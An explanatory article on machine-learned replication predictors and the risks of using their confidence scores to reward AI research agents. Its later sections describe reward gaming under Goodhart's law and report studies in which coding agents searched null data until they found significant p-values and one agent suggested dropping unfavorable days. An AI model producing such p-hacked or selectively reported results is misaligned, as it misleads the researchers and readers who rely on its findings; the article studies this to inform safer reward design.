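# Machine-Learned Predictions of Replicability as Rewards for Research Claims

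## What a replication predictor is and how it could serve as a reward

Replication means testing a published claim again with new data and very similar methods, to see whether the result holds beyond the original dataset. This is slow. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications, which took 270 authors about three years. Some researchers have therefore tried to forecast the outcome instead. A replication predictor is a model that outputs the probability that a claim would replicate. Its input may be the full text of a paper or only a few numbers from it, such as the sample size.

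The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that has coordinated several large replication projects, announced a public contest for such models called the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The Center calls a model's output a confidence score, which is a number between 0 and 1 that predicts how likely a claim is to replicate in a new sample of data. It hopes for methods that come close to the accuracy of expert judgment and real replications "in a few seconds". Scores available that quickly could help sort the existing literature. Developers could also use them to train a research agent, an AI system that chooses questions, runs analyses and writes up claims, by rewarding it for claims with high scores.

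### Replication and the statistics behind it

Researchers have used "replication" loosely, and the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates three checks. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data, testing its robustness means running other defensible analyses on the same data, and replicating it means testing the same question with independent data. The Center admits that some of its own "reproducibility projects" were replication projects. Reanalyzing the original data can expose a coding error or a missing file, but not a fluke in the sample, because every reanalysis uses that same sample.

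The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the claim has a 3% chance of being false.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. It rises with sample size and effect size. The replications in the psychology project had an average power of 0.92, so if all 97 original positive findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 should have come out significant again, but only 35 did. Published effects tend to be too large, because a small study reaches significance mostly when its estimate happens to come out large, and journals prefer significant results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the Open Science Collaboration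 found an average effect of 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications. The replications' real power to detect effects of that smaller size was well below 0.92.

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that have some property, here the share of tested hypotheses that are true or the share of published claims that replicate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Studies with 80% power detect 80 of them, and at the 0.05 threshold they also produce about 45 false positives from the other 900, so 64% of the significant findings are true. With 35% power, they detect only 35 true hypotheses and still produce about 45 false positives, so the share falls to 44%, even though every significant finding has p below 0.05 in both cases. The base rate is also the baseline a replication forecaster must beat, since someone who knows nothing else about a claim can still use it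 as a forecast.

### Where the labels come from

A predictor learns from claims labeled with their known replication outcomes. The Open Science Collaboration's Reproducibility Project: Psychology drew on the 2008 issues of three journals and usually replicated the last experiment in an article. The Many Labs projects had many laboratories repeat the same few experiments, which measures each effect precisely but yields few labels. The first, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, covered 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and *Many Labs 2* covered 28 findings with 15,305 participants. In economics, *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) replicated 18 studies from two leading journals. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated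 21 experiments with samples about five times the original size.

The largest of these projects is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it to create and evaluate automated confidence scores, and its replications served as the test data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported the outcomes for 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

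| Project | Claims replicated | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| First Many Labs project | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 97 with an original positive result | 35 (36%) |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Second Many Labs project | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| SCORE | 274, from 164 papers | 151 (55%) by claim; 49% by paper |

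The first row counts effects that held up consistently across the pooled samples, and the other rows count significant effects in the original direction. SCORE has two rates because some papers supplied several claims, and the lower rate weights every paper equally.

The rows add up to about 450 claims, which is very few for machine learning. The contest organisers could draw on a larger database of more than 3,000 replication effects, kept by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, but they had curated only 300 outcomes for use when they announced the contest.

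The labels are also not a representative sample of science. SCORE included only quantitative studies of human data that reported a positive result. Teams began replications for 198 of its 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, and they chose papers largely by what they could afford and had the expertise to do. In the psychology project, many of the articles that no team took on required macaques, eye trackers or brain scanners. A predictor trained on these labels therefore has few expensive studies and almost no null results to learn from.

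Replication outcomes are nevertheless partly predictable. Camerer and colleagues found that other researchers' beliefs about which of the 21 experiments would replicate were strongly related to the outcomes, which would be unlikely if failures were due to chance alone.

### The label depends on the success criterion

Turning a replication into a label requires a success criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the replication succeeded. The psychology project's success rate is nearly twice as high under its most lenient criterion as under its strictest.

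The usual criterion for a successful replication is a statistically significant effect in the original direction, which gives a replication rate of 36%. This criterion is simple and works for almost any kind of study. But it counts a replication with p = 0.04 as a success and one with p = 0.06 as a failure, although the two results hardly differ.

When the Open Science Collaboration instead asked each replication team whether its results had replicated the original effect, 39 of 100 teams answered yes. A third criterion was whether the original effect size fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data, and 47% of 95 studies met it. An imprecise replication meets this criterion easily because its interval is wide, while a precise one can fail it even when it confirms that there is an effect.

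The 68% figure comes from meta-analysis, which here means pooling the original study's result with the replication's. The pooled effect was significant in 51 of the 75 cases where it could be calculated. This method counts the original result as part of the evidence for itself. If a journal published that result because it was significant, the reported effect tends to be exaggerated, which also inflates the pooled estimate.

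Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to the SCORE replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Meta-analysis again gave the highest rate, and the lowest came from the confidence-interval test that had given 47% in psychology. Larger samples probably explain part of that drop, since they produce narrower intervals and the median SCORE replication had 545 observations, against about 70 in the psychology project. The "small telescopes" criterion is lenient in a different way, because a replication fails only if its data show that the true effect is smaller than one the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. About 69% of papers pass.

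The criteria also give conflicting results for individual papers. Correlations between pairs of criteria range from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. The highest is between statistical significance and the subjective verdicts, so the people who ran the replications were in effect judging success by the p-value.

Even an undisputed replication label is limited evidence about the original claim. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can miss a real effect because of sampling error, an unnoticed difference in setting, or a mistake in carrying out the protocol. A successful replication can repeat the original study's confounds and faulty measures, and so confirm a pattern that both teams misinterpret.

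### From one criterion to credibility in general

The philosopher Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, argues that people lose sight of all this once a model is in use. Philosophers of science call this mistake "inference by false ascent". Somebody designs a measure for one concrete purpose, others describe it more abstractly, and they then use it for other purposes that fit the abstract description, whether or not the measure suits them. Lee's example is the journal impact factor, which began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy, became a measure of "scientific impact", and ended up being used to judge individual articles and authors.

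Lee finds the same steps in a 2020 model by Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi, which learned from the psychology project. Its labels were the replication teams' own verdicts, by which 39% of the studies replicated. The article describes the model as predicting "replicability" and then recommends using it to improve confidence in findings. Lee argues that pooled evidence is a more suitable standard for judging how much confidence a claim deserves, as some epidemiologists have held. A small replication can miss significance even though its estimate almost exactly matches the original, in which case it supports the claim but is officially counted as a failure. On the pooled standard, 68% of the same studies succeed, so a model trained on the 39% labels can't be assumed to predict success reliably by that standard. Lee also acknowledges that using team verdicts let Yang, Youyou and Uzzi assemble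 413 studies for training and testing, because every project they drew on had recorded one.

Part of this can be answered. Pooling is a good guide to the truth only if the original studies are unbiased, and the replication projects give strong reasons to doubt that they are. Lee grants that a scientist could reasonably prefer the replication data alone for this reason. The criteria also overlap, so a model that predicted significance well would give some information about most of the others. A developer can avoid the first false step by stating the criterion: "This score estimates the chance of a significant effect in the same direction in a well-powered replication." That wording is clumsy, but readers are unlikely to take it as a guarantee that the claim is true.

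These answers do not resolve the objection to treating such a score as a general measure of credibility. In SCORE, researchers tested claims for reproducibility, robustness and replicability, and collected other indicators of quality. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), these measures were only weakly related to one another. An agent rewarded for one would therefore have little reason to improve on the rest.

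### How to measure a predictor's accuracy

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of claims the predictor classifies correctly when every score above 0.5 counts as a "yes". Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate. In a set where 80% of claims replicate, a program that always answers "yes" is 80% accurate, even though it cannot distinguish claims that replicate from those that don't.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem because it measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen replicable claim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-replicable one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds of the public contest, reports median AUCs of 0.53 and 0.66. The first is barely better than guessing, and the second means ranking the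 pair correctly about two times in three.

A predictor can rank claims well and still give misleading probabilities. It is calibrated when its probabilities match how often claims actually replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, claims scored 0.2 should replicate about 20% of the time, and claims scored 0.4 about 40%.

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average of (f − o)² over all claims, where f is the forecast and o is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failed one. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim replicates and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. If 80% of such claims replicate, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only half replicate, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster who knows nothing would get by answering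 0.5 every time. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* breaks the Brier score into three components. For claims grouped by the score they received, the arithmetic is:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It measures how hard the task is and peaks at 0.25, when half the claims replicate. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's replication rate and the base rate, so it grows as the predictor better separates claims that replicate from those that don't. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's score and its replication rate.

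Suppose a predictor gives 50 claims a score of 0.8 and another 50 a score of 0.3, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second replicate. The base rate is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25. The groups' replication rates, 0.7 and 0.3, each differ from the base rate by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. The high scores are too high by 0.1 and the low ones are exact, so calibration error is 0.005. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.215. Accuracy is 70% and AUC is 0.70, which look respectable beside a Brier score only a little under 0.25. Reports on replication predictors often show the same contrast. If the predictor raised its two scores to 0.99 and 0.6, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the claims would not change, but the Brier score would rise to about 0.30.

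### The score as a reward

A surrogate reward is a quick, cheap signal that a developer rewards in place of a desired outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. Here the desired outcome is a claim that replicates, and the surrogate is the predictor's confidence score. The agent picks a question, obtains data, runs an analysis and writes up a claim, which the predictor then scores. A training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did before a high score and less likely to repeat what it did before a low one. Because scoring takes seconds and requires no new data collection, the developer can repeat this process many thousands of times, which would be impossible if each claim had to be replicated.

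The Center for Open Science intends confidence scores to help readers, reviewers and funders decide which claims deserve attention and which need checking. Those scores are for papers that already exist, whereas an agent rewarded with the scores is trained to write papers that score well.

The agent and the predictor also have different incentives. A contest scores the predictor with the Brier score, which penalises false confidence, while the agent's reward is the forecast itself. If the predictor gives a claim 0.8, the agent receives 0.8 whether or not the claim would replicate. The predictor's squared error is 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, but nobody knows which unless someone runs the replication.

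A developer would also have to decide how much replicability to aim for. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the optimal replication rate, and that risky ideas in exploratory work produce many false leads and occasional large gains. Rewarding replicability alone would steer an agent away from such ideas, so the developer would also need to reward importance or novelty.

The more serious worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it. This differs from the false ascent Lee describes, in which users misread what a score measures, because here the papers themselves change. A replication predictor captures which features were correlated with replication in past papers, whose authors weren't rewarded for a predictor's score. Some of those features make a claim more replicable. Others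 are surface cues, and changing them doesn't affect whether the claim replicates.

Two questions need separate evidence: how accurate replication predictors are on ordinary papers, and how accurate they remain on papers that an agent has written to score well. Poor accuracy on ordinary papers would be enough to rule out the reward, because the agent would be learning from noise. Good accuracy on ordinary papers would still leave the second question open, as a small example shows.

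Suppose half the claims in a set of past papers have some feature, and that claims with it replicated 70% of the time and claims without it 30%. A predictor that assigns these two groups probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. An agent whose claims lack the feature and replicate 30% of the time then learns to add it to everything it writes. If the feature makes findings sturdier, the agent's claims may rise to a 70% replication rate, matching their predicted score of 0.7. If it is a surface cue, the claims also score 0.7 but still replicate 30% of the time. The predictor's Brier score on the agent's papers is then 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 for every claim. Testing the predictor on the past papers can't distinguish these cases, because its Brier score there is 0.21 in both.

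## Predicting replication from the p-value alone

The simplest replication predictor uses only one number from a paper, the p-value of its finding. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, the economists Vu and Faridani (2026) derived a formula that converts this p-value into the probability that the finding would replicate, given an estimate of how large true effects tend to be in its field. The formula is a natural baseline because a more elaborate model is worth building only if it predicts replication better. It is also the easiest predictor to analyze as a reward, because one can calculate which ways of getting a small p-value make a claim more replicable.

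### The model

The formula uses z-values. A z-value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true effect by chance. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-value of ±1.96, and a p-value of 0.01 to ±2.58. The model also divides true effects by the standard error, so a true effect of 1 is as large as the standard error of the study that measures it.

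The first three of the model's four steps come from Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy's *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017).

1. Draw a true effect θ from π, the distribution of true effects in the field.
2. Run a study. Its z-value is θ plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Publish the result with a probability that depends only on the size of the z-value. Journals might publish nearly every significant result and few others.
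4. Replicate the study with the same sample size. The new z-value is the same θ plus fresh noise, and the replication succeeds if it reaches 1.96 in the original direction.

The probability that a published finding with p-value p replicates is then:

r(p) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − θ)] φ(c − θ) π(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ φ(c − θ) π(θ) dθ

Here c is the z-value that corresponds to p, φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x. The term in square brackets is the chance that a replication succeeds if the true effect is θ. The rest is a weight, which is larger when effects of size θ are common in the field and when they are likely to produce the observed z-value. So r(p) is the average chance of replication across all the true effects that could have produced the result, weighted by how plausible each one is. Because p-values don't indicate an effect's direction, the formula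 treats the original direction as positive and uses a version of π that is symmetric around zero.

Suppose true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a study reports p = 0.05, so its z-value is 1.96. The noise in a z-value also has variance 1, so the true effects behind such results average half the observed value, or 0.98, with variance 0.5. A replication adds its own noise, so its z-value has mean 0.98, variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and standard deviation 1.22. It succeeds if its z-value is at least 1.96, which is 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. This happens about 21% of the time.

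If the true effect equaled the estimate, the replication would succeed 50% of the time. The gap between 50% and 21% comes from the winner's curse, the tendency of significant estimates to be too large.

### Estimates for real fields

The formula requires an estimate of π. Vu and Faridani used estimates for three sets of studies that earlier projects had tried to replicate: the economics experiments, the 2008 psychology findings, and the social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The estimates are based only on the original studies, which left the replications for testing. They rely on the assumption that the size of true effects follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities.

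| Original p-value | Worked example | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| p-value needed for 0.8 | 0.000000002 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The first four rows give the probability that a same-sized replication succeeds. A finding at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 has at most a one-in-four chance. That is only three to six percentage points higher than at p = 0.10, though many researchers treat the difference as the step from a hint to a finding. Only 3 of the 18 economics findings have p-values small enough to reach a probability of 0.8.

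These low figures don't mean that most significant findings are false. Vu and Faridani call a true effect a "near null" if it is so small that a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of reaching significance in the effect's direction. In experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being a near null. A successful replication lowers that to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often fail to detect modest but real effects. In the social science experiments, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 76% chance of being a near null before any replication.

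The results depend heavily on the pool. Andrews and Kasy had already noted that a finding replicates with probability 0.025 if every true effect is zero, and with probability near 1 if all true effects are very large. Vu and Faridani applied a second method, which makes no assumption about the shape of π, to 21,740 test statistics from leading economics journals. At p = 0.05, it gives a replication probability of 0.34 for randomized trials and 0.43 to 0.50 for observational designs, which have much larger samples. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, so the same underlying effect becomes a larger θ.

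Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, fitted a similar model to 16 collections of results covering about 180,000 studies, and got 0.30 to 0.44 at the same threshold. They stress that the direction of such results is usually right, with an estimated chance of a correct sign of at least 85% in every collection but one, where it is 81%. A reward based on r(p) would therefore give low scores to many claims that are right about the direction of an effect but come from small studies. A developer may choose to score such claims low, since a claim nobody can confirm at the original sample size is of limited use.

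### How well it predicts real replications

Vu and Faridani tested the formula on 70 replicated studies that also had prediction markets. In these markets, academics traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, and the final price was taken as the probability of replication. Most replicators had used larger samples than the original studies, so the test used a version of the formula adjusted to their sample-size rules. The 0.25 figure for a same-sized replication in economics is therefore extrapolated from a model that did well in the test, not measured directly by the replications.

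The table gives Brier scores. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a forecaster who assigned every claim the overall success rate of its project.

| Field | P-value formula | Prediction markets | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.188 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| Social science | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| All, fields weighted equally | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.235 |

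Vu and Faridani say that the formula slightly outperforms the markets, but the pooled difference is only 0.004, and they report no standard error or test for it. The formula did better than the markets in economics, worse in social science and equally well in psychology. At most 18 economics studies account for a third of the total weight. If the two forecasts for one of those studies were 0.2 apart and its outcome had been the opposite, the pooled difference would have shifted by about 0.007, enough to reverse the ranking. The result is best read as a tie, which is still remarkable because the traders could read the papers and use what they knew about the field.

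Neither method does much better than the constant forecast, and in psychology both do slightly worse. The comparison is a little unfair to both methods, because the constant forecast uses the success rate before the results are known, and the rates come from whole projects, whereas the markets covered only some of the psychology studies. Even so, an improvement from 0.235 to 0.216 is small.

The formula appeared well calibrated across the pooled studies, but it was probably less so within each field. When Vu and Faridani regressed the outcomes on the forecasts, the fitted line for the formula was very close to the line of perfect calibration (p = 0.762 for a test of the difference). The markets were too optimistic, though the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.084). But a test on 70 studies can miss sizeable errors, and errors in different fields can cancel. With the replicators' sample sizes,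 the model's expected success rate is 57% in economics, 53% in psychology and 53% in social science, while the projects' actual rates were 61%, 36% and 62%. The sets of studies don't match exactly, since the model covers only about three quarters of the psychology findings, but the formula was probably too optimistic about psychology and somewhat too pessimistic about the other two fields. A developer who used the formula as a reward in a single field could not rely on the pooled result.

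The economics and psychology replicators aimed for about 92% power, but the expected rates are still low because the replicators chose their sample sizes as if the original estimates were exactly right. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) shows that this method gives less power than intended on average.

### Why selective publication does not bias the formula

If journals select results on the p-value alone, their preference for significant results doesn't distort forecasts based on published p-values. Suppose 1,000 studies end with p = 0.05 and 250 of them would replicate. If journals publish 90% of these studies, readers see about 900, of which about 225 would replicate. If journals publish only 10%, readers see about 100, of which about 25 would replicate. The share is a quarter either way, because selecting on the p-value alone doesn't favor studies with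 large true effects over others with the same p-value. The probability of publication multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of that share, so it cancels.

Selective publication still matters when estimating π. If null results are missing and the estimate doesn't correct for their absence, the field's true effects look larger than they are and every forecast is too high. The estimates in the table include this correction.

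The cancellation also depends on when the selection happens. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, explains this with an example about students. Their true abilities follow the same normal distribution as the true effects in the worked example, and their test scores add noise of variance 1. A college admits everyone who scores above zero. For an admitted student who scored 1, the best estimate of ability is 0.5, the same as without an admission rule, because the college selected students and scores together. In Yekutieli's other case, every student stays in the group and only the scores are selected, as though each student retook the test until the score was positive. The best estimate for a score of 1 is then 0.10, because weak students get more retakes, which makes a good score weaker evidence of ability.

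*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that, for online experiments, no adjustment is necessary when selection acts on the effect and its estimate jointly. Journals select this way when they choose among finished studies of different questions. Whether a research agent does too depends on how it gets its small p-values.

### What an agent can do to the p-value

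Suppose an agent tests twenty hypotheses from the pool in the worked example, each about a different effect and with its own data, and writes up only the result with the smallest p-value. If that p-value is 0.01, the claim replicates 29% of the time, the same as if the agent had run only that test. This is because the agent has selected effects and estimates together, as a journal does. Yekutieli reports a similar finding by Stephen Senn, that choosing a drug because it had the best trial result out of many doesn't change what its trial implies about its true effect. The reward works as intended here, because the agent earns more by finding stronger results, and those replicate more often.

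If the agent draws its hypotheses from a poorer pool, with true effects typically half as large (a variance of 0.25 instead of 1), a result with p = 0.01 replicates about 9% of the time, but a predictor that still uses the old π scores it at 0.29. An agent's pool could realistically be poorer. Researchers decide which questions are worth a study, and the published pool reflects those decisions, whereas an agent can easily generate thousands of hypotheses, most of which may have little to support them. Differences between human fields are already large enough to make scores inaccurate. The economics curve would score a social science finding with p = 0.01 at 0.40, while the social science curve scores it at 0.23.

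Predictions from the p-value also fail when an agent analyzes the same effect repeatedly, even if the effect comes from the pool the model assumes. The model assumes that each true effect gets one draw of noise. Suppose instead that the agent analyzes one effect from the original pool twenty times, with independent noise each time, and reports the analysis with the smallest p-value. If that p-value is 0.01, the claim replicates about 11% of the time. When the agent tested twenty different effects and reported the same p-value, its claim replicated 29% of the time. A predictor that uses only the p-value gives both claims the same score.

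The problem is easiest to see with a true null, an effect of exactly zero. It replicates 2.5% of the time, because noise alone pushes a z-value past 1.96 in a given direction that often. A single analysis has a 1% chance of giving p below 0.01, and the chance that at least one of twenty independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The economics formula gives such a result a reward of 0.40 or more, at least sixteen times its actual chance of replicating. A score of 0.8 requires p below 0.00006, and the agent would need about 11,600 independent analyses for an even chance of finding one.

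Analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, because they reuse the same observations. Twenty of them therefore usually offer fewer than twenty separate chances at a low p-value. But agents can run a great many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to one dataset and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

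### Agents already search for significance

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often such a search produces a low p-value when there is no effect to find. They simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome, and asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the details of the regression. It reported p of 0.05 or less in 97 of the 99 usable cases. In the same kind of test, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. In case the simulated data had led to unusual behavior, the researchers also gave GPT-6-Luna data from three real studies with a placebo treatment, and the rate was 97%.

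When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on fresh null datasets, only 4.1% to 5.9% came out significant in either direction, so roughly 2% to 3% would replicate in the original direction. The economics formula would score every significant finding at 0.25 or higher. In this experiment the agents searched for findings in data with no real effects, and the rates would be less extreme on datasets that contain some. But the prompt was mild, asking the agents to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and nobody had trained them to produce small p-values. An agent trained on r(p) would have a direct incentive to produce them.

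Similar behavior has occurred in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), on experiments comparing two versions of a product, describes sessions in which an agent suggested dropping data from unfavorable days to help an experimenter get a positive result.

The final write-up often gives no sign of the search for significance. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check 160 reports for major methodological errors, and 86% passed, even though agents with opposing assigned beliefs had reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this effect of assigned beliefs disappeared in newer models, but the search for significance persisted. GPT-6-Luna agents ignored their assigned beliefs, yet the same model found significance in 97 of 99 null datasets. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of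 analyses they had tried, but this didn't fix the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for depended on the data.

Vu and Faridani are not very worried about p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired p-value. If a researcher reports a true p-value of 0.06 as 0.049, the forecast hardly changes, because the curve is nearly flat there. They also note that some observational designs in economics show more signs of p-hacking than randomized trials but still have higher estimated replicability, because their samples are larger. Both points are reasonable for human researchers, who mostly want to get past 0.05, but they are less reassuring for an agent rewarded with r(p). Such an agent has no reason to stop at 0.05, since the score keeps rising from 0.25 to 0.8 as the p-value falls to 0.00006. Van Zwet and colleagues are more cautious and don't extend their optimism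 to results where there is good reason to doubt the integrity of the analysis.

A developer could try to correct the p-value before scoring it. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random subsets of the data. They divide how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favorable by how often it picks it overall, then multiply the reported p-value by this ratio. For GPT-6-Luna on the simulated null datasets, the median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With the correction, false positives fell to 5.1% on the simulated data and 5.9% on the real data. However, the simulated result took 640 reruns of the agent for each finding, which would make the reward slow and expensive to compute. The correction also misses real effects. In a version of the trial where the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected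 an effect in about half of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance.

It would take fewer resources to hide part of the data from the agent, let it choose one analysis using the rest, and compute the rewarded p-value on the hidden part. Each claim would then get a single fresh draw of noise, as the model assumes. But the agent would have less data to explore, and the smaller hidden sample would make real effects harder to detect. Hiding data also wouldn't correct for a poorer pool of hypotheses, because the formula would still assume that the agent's hypotheses are as promising as those in the studies used to estimate π.

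## A model built on study features

Vu and Faridani's formula uses one number from each paper. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, had earlier trained a model on many features, including the experiment's design, the paper's length and the makeup of the author team. It was the founding model of its kind, but later systems, which read the full text, have superseded it. It is still useful here because its list of inputs is short enough to consider what would happen if an agent changed each one.

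### The data and the features

Altmejd and colleagues started with 144 effects: 100 from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, 18 from the economics replications and 26 from the first and third Many Labs projects. After dropping cases with missing values, they had 131 pairs of an original study and its replication. By the usual success criterion, 56 replications succeeded and 75 failed, so always predicting failure would be right 57% of the time.

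The statistical features include the original sample size, effect size, p-value and power, and whether the claim concerns an interaction, which is an effect that depends on a second variable. "Reminders raise donations" is a main effect, while "reminders raise donations more among older people" is an interaction. Other features describe the paper and its authors, such as citations, page count, seniority and gender, or how the experimenters paid their participants. The rest describe the planned replication, such as whether it would take place in the same country. Altmejd and colleagues collected as many features as they could and offered no theoretical reason for including any of them.

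The model was just as accurate without the features that describe the replication, so a developer could apply it to a research agent's new claim, which has no replication plan yet.

### How the model learns

The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts studies into groups with a series of yes/no tests and predicts each group's success rate. The smallest useful tree for these data has one test, which is whether the claim is an interaction. Only 8 of the 41 interaction effects replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects, so the tree scores interactions at 0.20 and everything else at 0.53. It classifies 62% of the 131 studies correctly and has an AUC of 0.65, but both figures were measured on the same studies used to calculate the two scores.

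Further tests divide the studies into smaller groups. A second test might split each group by sample size, and a third by p-value. With 131 studies, the groups soon contain only a handful of cases, and the tree starts to fit noise. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, 1,001 in this case. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the studies and chooses from a random subset of the features at each split. The trees make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels some of them.

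Altmejd and colleagues used nested cross-validation to estimate accuracy on new studies. They first set aside a fifth of the data, about 26 studies. To choose settings, such as how many features each split could consider, they divided the other four fifths into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. They then retrained the model with the best settings on the full four fifths and tested it on the studies they had set aside. Repeating this with different divisions of the data gave 100 estimates. Separating the two steps matters because choosing settings on the same studies used to measure accuracy would make the model look better than it is. Some of this bias remained, because the team also compared several algorithms on the set-aside studies and kept the best one.

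### How accurate it was

The forest classified about 70% of the held-out studies correctly. Its AUC is given as 0.77 in the article's abstract and 0.79 in the results. A linear model with the same features reached 0.72, and a forest that used only the original effect size and p-value reached about the same. Most of the full forest's ability to rank claims therefore came from the strength of the original result, and the other features together added perhaps 0.07 to the AUC.

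The model correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. At those rates, across the 131 studies, it would approve about 46 claims, of which about 15 would fail to replicate, and reject about 85, of which about 25 would replicate. If its predictions were used as a reward, an agent would earn high scores for a fair number of claims that don't replicate and would learn to avoid some kinds of claim that do.

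Altmejd and colleagues also tested the model more strictly, on the 21 experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. They registered their predictions before anyone ran the replications, so they could not adjust the model afterwards. The model classified 15 of the 21 correctly (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. That matches the cross-validated result, but predicting that every experiment would replicate would have been right for 13 of the 21.

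The model's probabilities were less impressive. The mean absolute error, the average distance between a forecast and the outcome of 0 or 1, was 0.43 for the model, 0.35 for a survey of researchers and 0.30 for a prediction market. A constant forecast equal to the project's success rate would have scored 0.47. Unlike the Brier score, this measure favors extreme forecasts, so it is a little unfair to a cautious model. Answering 1 for all 21 studies would have scored 0.38, better than the model. Still, the market was clearly better on this set, and when the two disagreed, the model had often wrongly predicted a failure.

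That pessimism plausibly came from the training data, in which 43% of replications succeeded, compared with 62% in the new project, whose replicators used much larger samples. The training replications varied little in power, so the model could not easily learn that larger replications are more likely to succeed. Across a wider set of 104 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time, about as often as the model in its own tests. Altmejd and colleagues note that these samples are too small to show which method is better.

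### Noise limits every predictor

Even a perfect predictor would make mistakes, because a replication's outcome is partly luck. If an effect is real and each replication has 90% power to detect it, the best possible forecaster predicts success every time and is wrong once in ten. For this reason, Altmejd and colleagues put the maximum accuracy below 100%, and probably below 90%. The model's accuracy of 69% is 38% of the way from a coin flip's 50% to 100%, but 48% of the way from 50% to 90%. Always predicting failure would be right 57% of the time, and from that higher baseline the model is 36% of the way to 90%.

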